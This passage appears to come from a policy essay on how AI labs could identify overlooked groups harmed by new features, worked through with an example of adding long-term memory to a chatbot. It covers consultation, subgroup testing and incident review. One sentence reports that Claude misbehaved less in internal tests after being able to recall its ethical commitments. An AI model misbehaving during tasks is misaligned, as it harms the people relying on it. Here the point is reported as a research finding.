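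People will still disagree about borderline cases, so the city should settle the rule before it sees the lists. Someone who doesn't know which team wrote which entry should apply it, and the city should repeat the calculation with broader and narrower versions of the rule. If the estimates range from 2.5 to 10, it should report that range instead of the single estimate of 5.

Even a rough estimate can help the city decide whether to keep looking. Once someone has merged duplicate names and removed groups that face no distinct risk, the remaining errors will mostly make the estimate too low. An estimate of 10 missing groups is therefore a good reason for another round of interviews, while an estimate of zero is only weak evidence that the list is complete. Even without the formula, the overlap shows that team A missed a third of the groups on team B's list, so a city relying on A alone would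 have left out at least five.

The city can't learn from the estimate who the missing groups are or how badly the assistant could hurt them. If five groups are missing, all five might face nothing worse than a slow reply, or one might be families who lose their homes.

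## How AI labs could adopt these methods

The big AI labs already consult doctors, clergy, users and, occasionally, people who never use their products. To find overlooked groups, they would need to ask some different people, ask them earlier, and keep a dated record of the answers.

### What the labs do now

In October 2025, OpenAI formed a council of eight experts to advise it on healthy relationships between people and AI. Their fields include psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. OpenAI had already asked some of them which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seems distressed (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). Mental health clinicians from a separate Global Physician Network help test ChatGPT's responses. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council;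 suicide prevention expert not included* points out that the council had no suicide prevention expert, although the clinicians' work covers crisis intervention. By February 2026, both bodies were working on a feature that lets adults choose someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Neither body includes teenagers in distress, although the experts may know a great deal about them.

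OpenAI has also asked the public about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts each and ranked four possible answers to every prompt. OpenAI then adopted some changes to the Model Spec, deferred others and rejected the rest. Participants had to be able to read English. They also had little room to raise risks that OpenAI hadn't thought of, because the company chose the prompts.

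For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic's model Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages, all of whom had a Claude account. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its first survey to reach non-users, in which 51,993 Americans picked their worries from a list of 20 harms. The survey was online, so it still missed people without internet access.

Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that research on how people use Claude leads to changes in the model's behaviour, new tests and product improvements. Anthropic has also held discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* says the company hopes these discussions will inform Claude's constitution (its statement of the model's values) and the behaviours it tests. One discussion led to an experiment in which Claude could call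 up a reminder of its ethical commitments mid-task, and Claude misbehaved less in several internal tests.

Google describes the most direct link between consultation and risk assessment. Its *G7 Hiroshama AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says that outside experts and trusted testers help the company map risks, and that it uses incident reports to identify more. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that after a launch, staff look at user feedback, usage logs, social media and reports from trusted partners. A Google DeepMind job advertisement, *Research Strategist, Emerging Impacts Team, DeepMind*, describes running workshops and expert consultations, and presenting project assessments to an internal responsibility and safety council. The advertisement shows what the company wanted from the job, but not how often such workshops take place.

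Most of this input therefore goes into rules for the models' behaviour, product features and ordinary safety tests. All three companies manage catastrophic risks under separate frameworks that seldom describe the people at risk.

### What companies are told to do and what they do

Few companies outside the frontier labs seem to consult widely either. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* compared 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations with a survey of 130 AI practitioners and interviews with ten of them. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to share out power over decisions, and 22 recommended it to anticipate risks better, but the practitioners mostly involved stakeholders to find out what users and customers wanted.

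| Group | Practitioners who said their system affects it | Practitioners who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

Only about a third of those who thought the system affected non-users involved any of them, even if we assume that everyone who involved non-users also thought the system affected non-users. The same calculation for the general public gives one in seven.

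When asked who decides whom to involve, 44 per cent of the practitioners named the developers, 35 per cent senior executives, 35 per cent the legal team and only 14 per cent someone responsible for ethics. Outsiders mostly took part in prototype trials and usability tests, when a company can still adjust the interface but has usually decided the product's purpose. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but his managers were interested only in whether the press would notice.

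The practitioners were mostly men in the UK, so the figures may not describe a lab in San Francisco. They had also answered an advertisement about stakeholder involvement, so they were probably keener on it than their colleagues, and the true gap may be wider.

### Seven steps, with one example

Suppose a lab plans to add long-term memory to its general-purpose chatbot, which currently retains nothing between conversations. The chatbot would save facts about its users and draw on them months later. The table shows how the lab could look for groups that the new feature puts at risk. The costs are rough guesses for a company that already employs researchers and testers, and they exclude fixing whatever the lab finds.

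| Step | Input | Output | Rough cost | Timing | Groups added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish the groups considered | Threat model and test plans | Dated list | 2 staff days | Written 16 weeks before launch | None |
| 2. Have two teams list groups separately | Short description of the feature | Merged list, and the overlap | 8 staff days | 15 weeks before | People who share an account; people seeking abortions where they are illegal; newly divorced or bereaved people; older people |
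| 3. Follow referrals | First contacts | More groups, and people to consult | 15 staff days and $3,000 | 14 to 11 weeks before | Women whose partners read their phones |
| 4. Hold mapping sessions | 60 people, half of them non-users | Ranked risks | 20 staff days and $9,000 | 12 to 9 weeks before | People whom users talk about |
| 5. Test by subgroup | The full list | Failure rate for each group | 30 staff days | 8 to 3 weeks before | None, and one removed |
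| 6. Review incidents | Complaints, press reports and lawsuits | Causes, each with an owner and a deadline | 5 staff days a month | From launch | People who have recovered from mania |
| 7. Publish what changed | Records of the other steps | A public answer for each group | 3 staff days | At launch, then twice a year | None |

### Listing the groups

The lab's first list has four groups: users under 18, users in mental distress, users who discuss their health, and users with hacked accounts. Next to each group, the lab records whether it has consulted the group and whether it has measured the risk to it. This gives the lab a dated list to check later findings against, though it doesn't add any new groups.

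The lab gives the list to an outside auditor straight away and publishes it at launch. Publishing it sooner would reveal an unannounced feature and spoil the next step, which depends on two teams working independently.

People who work on catastrophic risks have good reason to be wary of searching for omitted stakeholder groups. A pathogen designed with a model's help could kill millions of people, and a longer list of stakeholders wouldn't protect any of them. If a day of a safety researcher's time reduces that danger even slightly, it seems wrong to spend that day on bereaved chatbot users.

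Most of the work suits people outside the safety team, such as product researchers and customer support staff. The steps up to launch take 78 staff days. In a lab with 100 safety staff who each work 220 days a year, that would be less than 0.4 per cent of their time even if they did all of it. The attention of the lab's leaders is harder to share, because discussing shared accounts takes time they could spend on the risk of biological weapons. A lab should therefore save the full procedure for launches that affect new groups of people, or affect people in a new way, as adding memory does. If it has to choose, it should finish its tests for catastrophic capabilities first.

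For the second step, the lab gives two teams of six people half a day each. Team A has security engineers and a privacy lawyer, and team B has support staff and clinicians. Both teams name users under 18, users in mental distress, users who discuss their health, and people who share an account. Only team A names users whose accounts are hacked and people who ask about abortion where it is illegal. Only team B names older people and people who have recently divorced or lost a partner. Together the teams name eight groups, four of them new, and the overlap suggests that at least one more is missing.

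Published sources already support three of the four new entries. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), a study of privacy in AI agents with memory, warns that people who share an account may be able to retrieve each other's information because deletion is unreliable. Google admits in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that its personalised assistant may struggle with changes in relationships, such as divorce. Women interviewed for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) worried that the government could obtain what they told chatbots about their reproductive health. Two employees could have found all of this in an afternoon, so the most useful result of the teams' work may be the overlap between their findings.

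### Asking outsiders

The lab then asks 30 people who else it should talk to, and pays each of them $100 for an hour. The head of customer support recommends a domestic abuse charity, and the charity describes women whose partners insist on reading their phones. These women need their own entry because separate profiles, the obvious protection for people who share an account, wouldn't help them. A woman might ask the chatbot how to find a flat of her own. If her partner later picks up her phone and types "What do you know about me?", the answer could put her in danger.

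Talking to outsiders is risky for the lab too. A rival could learn about the feature, a journalist could publish a half-finished plan, and an abuser could use a detailed list of vulnerable people to work out how to exploit the memory. Employees may also fear for their jobs. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, for what it called mishandling sensitive information. They say it punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that people who work on safety rely on working closely with outside experts.

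The lab can conduct most interviews without revealing secrets. Other companies' chatbots already have memory, so it can ask the charity about "a chatbot that remembers what people tell it" without mentioning its own plans. For a truly new kind of product, the lab would have to describe the product to get a useful answer, so it should write down in advance what employees may tell outsiders and who can approve exceptions. Without these rules, cautious employees will consult nobody. When the lab publishes the list, it can leave out details that would help an abuser.

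The lab then runs the mapping sessions. It invites randomly chosen households in two cities by post, to reach people who are offline. From those who reply, it picks 60 adults, making sure that half of the 60 have never used a chatbot. It asks them how a chatbot that remembers conversations could harm them or someone they know, and then asks them to rank their answers. Four of the non-users worry about what their relatives tell the chatbot about them, and all four rank this first. For example, a woman might ask for advice about her brother's schizophrenia. The chatbot saves the diagnosis, and her brother can't see or delete the record.

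Only 7 per cent of the participants named this risk, so a score based mainly on popularity would rank it low. The lab has now found two groups, including the women whose partners read their phones, since the overlap suggested that at least one was missing.

The people a lab consults may get very little from it. Speakers in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025) described affected communities that companies approach only after something has gone wrong, and that often have to use their own time and money. This is especially hard on small organisations. If ten labs each consult the same domestic abuse charity about four launches a year, for three hours each time, the charity loses 120 hours, or three weeks of one employee's time, and women who need its help might have to wait longer.

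A lab can reduce the burden on a domestic abuse charity it consults by paying the charity and sharing its answers with other labs, since the danger from a partner who reads someone's phone is much the same whichever company made the chatbot. The lab should also send the charity its results and accept a refusal without asking again. Payment doesn't make it easier for a woman to describe her abuse to a stranger, though, and a charity that depends on a lab's fees may find it harder to criticise the lab.

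### Testing before launch

For the fifth step, the testers invent 200 accounts for each new group they can test this way and 200 more for ordinary users. Each account has several weeks of conversations. The testers ask the chatbot everyday questions and count harmful recalls, where it reveals a saved fact to the wrong person or treats an outdated one as true.

| Invented accounts | Accounts with a harmful recall | Rate |
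|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 6 | 3% |
| People who share an account | 44 | 22% |
| Newly divorced or bereaved people | 30 | 15% |
| Women whose partners read their phones | 24 | 12% |
| People whom users talk about | 20 | 10% |
| Older people | 7 | 3.5% |

The test adds no groups and removes only older people, who fare about the same as everyone else. The lab takes them off the list of groups at distinct risk and records why. The table doesn't include people who ask about abortion because the danger to them is that a court could demand their data, and a perfectly accurate memory would increase that danger. For them, the lab checks whether its staff can still retrieve a conversation after the user has deleted it.

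The four original groups need new tests too. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of ChatGPT users from the Global South, found that the chatbot's memory disproportionately kept high-risk diagnoses when it condensed long conversations. Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes guardrails for sensitive topics in the company's personalised assistant. Such guardrails might stop a chatbot from bringing up a diagnosis but still let it ask a widow what her husband would like for his birthday.

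Testing by subgroup can threaten privacy. The obvious way to measure how well the chatbot treats women who ask about abortion is to identify them, but that creates a list that a prosecutor would want. If the list leaked, it could hurt these women more than any error the lab was looking for.

Invented accounts avoid most of this problem, because nobody has to label a real user. For surveys, the lab can use a panel whose members have already agreed to describe themselves. Anthropic did this through the polling company YouGov, so it could compare answers by age, gender, education and ethnicity without attaching those traits to anyone's Claude account. But invented accounts are only as realistic as the testers can make them. After launch, the lab may never learn how often the chatbot fails real women in this position, and for the most sensitive groups it should probably accept not knowing.

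The tests finish three weeks before the launch date and show a failure rate of 22 per cent. Managers could reasonably say that a delay would keep a useful feature from millions of people and may lose them to a rival that tested less. They could add that real use reveals problems no workshop would. OpenAI calls releasing a system and learning from its use "iterative deployment". David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the company's launch safety reports, resigned in 2026 and wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

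Real use reveals new problems, but that is no reason to launch with one the lab has already measured. The lab runs the first five steps while engineers are still building the feature, so they delay the launch only if they reveal a serious problem. The lab can also launch in stages, as Google does by country and language. In the example, the lab could launch memory on time for people who confirm that nobody else uses their account, and build separate profiles for the rest. A few problems will have no such workaround, so someone needs the authority to delay the launch.

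### After launch

Four months after the chatbot's memory feature launches, a man complains. Soon after the launch, during a manic episode, he had told the chatbot that he was going to sell his flat and build a perpetual motion machine. He has since recovered, but when he asked it for a soup recipe, it also asked how the sale was going and offered to draft the advertisement.

The lab had included users in mental distress from the start, but its tests covered only people who were ill at the time of the conversation. *FTA-Mem* (2026), which presents a memory system for long conversations, warns that incorrect or over-interpreted memories may persist and influence later answers, and that inferred emotional states are especially ambiguous. At the next monthly review, the lab assigns the problem to the head of the memory team, with a 30-day deadline. Testers invent 200 accounts of people who have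 recovered from mania and find 26 harmful recalls, or 13 per cent. Because of that result, people who have recovered count as a caught omission.

The named owner and the deadline matter as much as the review. In 2018, British officials noticed that their pandemic plans defined vulnerable people vaguely, but they did too little about it. A deadline at least makes this kind of inaction visible. The lab still depends on complaints, so it will learn about the man with the flat sooner than about the brother with schizophrenia, who doesn't know that the chatbot has a record of him.

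Finally, the lab publishes what it did for each group. For example, it might report that people who share an account now have separate profiles, and that their rate of harmful recalls has fallen from 22 to 4 per cent. It might also explain that it rejected a request to let non-users search for their own names because a stalker could use the same search. OpenAI has published this kind of answer in its account of its public consultation, which separates the changes it adopted from those it didn't.

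### Consultation without power

A lab could follow all seven steps and still ignore everyone it consulted. According to The Decoder, which cites the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's council unanimously opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT in January 2026. Its members argued that AI-generated erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age checks. OpenAI had already told them it planned to go ahead. The feature missed its original launch date, the start of 2026, but was still forthcoming according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Nothing in these reports suggests that the council had any power to stop it.

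Consultation that doesn't change what a company does may be worse than none, because the company can still point to its distinguished advisers. Partnership on AI's *AI Needs Inclusive Stakeholder Engagement Now More Than Ever* calls this "participation washing". The term also applies when companies use people's work without proper pay or credit.

Publishing an answer to each group makes it harder for a lab to ignore a warning, since it has to say that it is doing so and give a reason. A promise to publish these answers is stronger if the lab makes it before it knows the results. In 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked and proposed priorities for making AI safe. OpenAI had agreed beforehand to consider and respond to their views, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*.

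A duty to respond gives affected groups much less power than a vote. Some critics would give these groups a veto, which has some appeal when a group faces severe harm but might hurt other people with a strong claim. In Anthropic's interviews, many people who struggle with planning and organisation said AI helped them remember things and finish tasks. If the women whose partners read their phones could block AI memory altogether, these users would lose help they may badly need.

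A reasonable compromise would be to let someone outside the lab postpone a launch by up to 30 days whenever a group on the list fails its test. This would give the lab time to find a fix and a reason to start looking early. The lab would still make the final decision and answer for it, as OpenAI says it does for its own decisions. The power should go to an outsider because more Americans trust independent experts than AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used (43 per cent against 15 per cent in Anthropic's survey).
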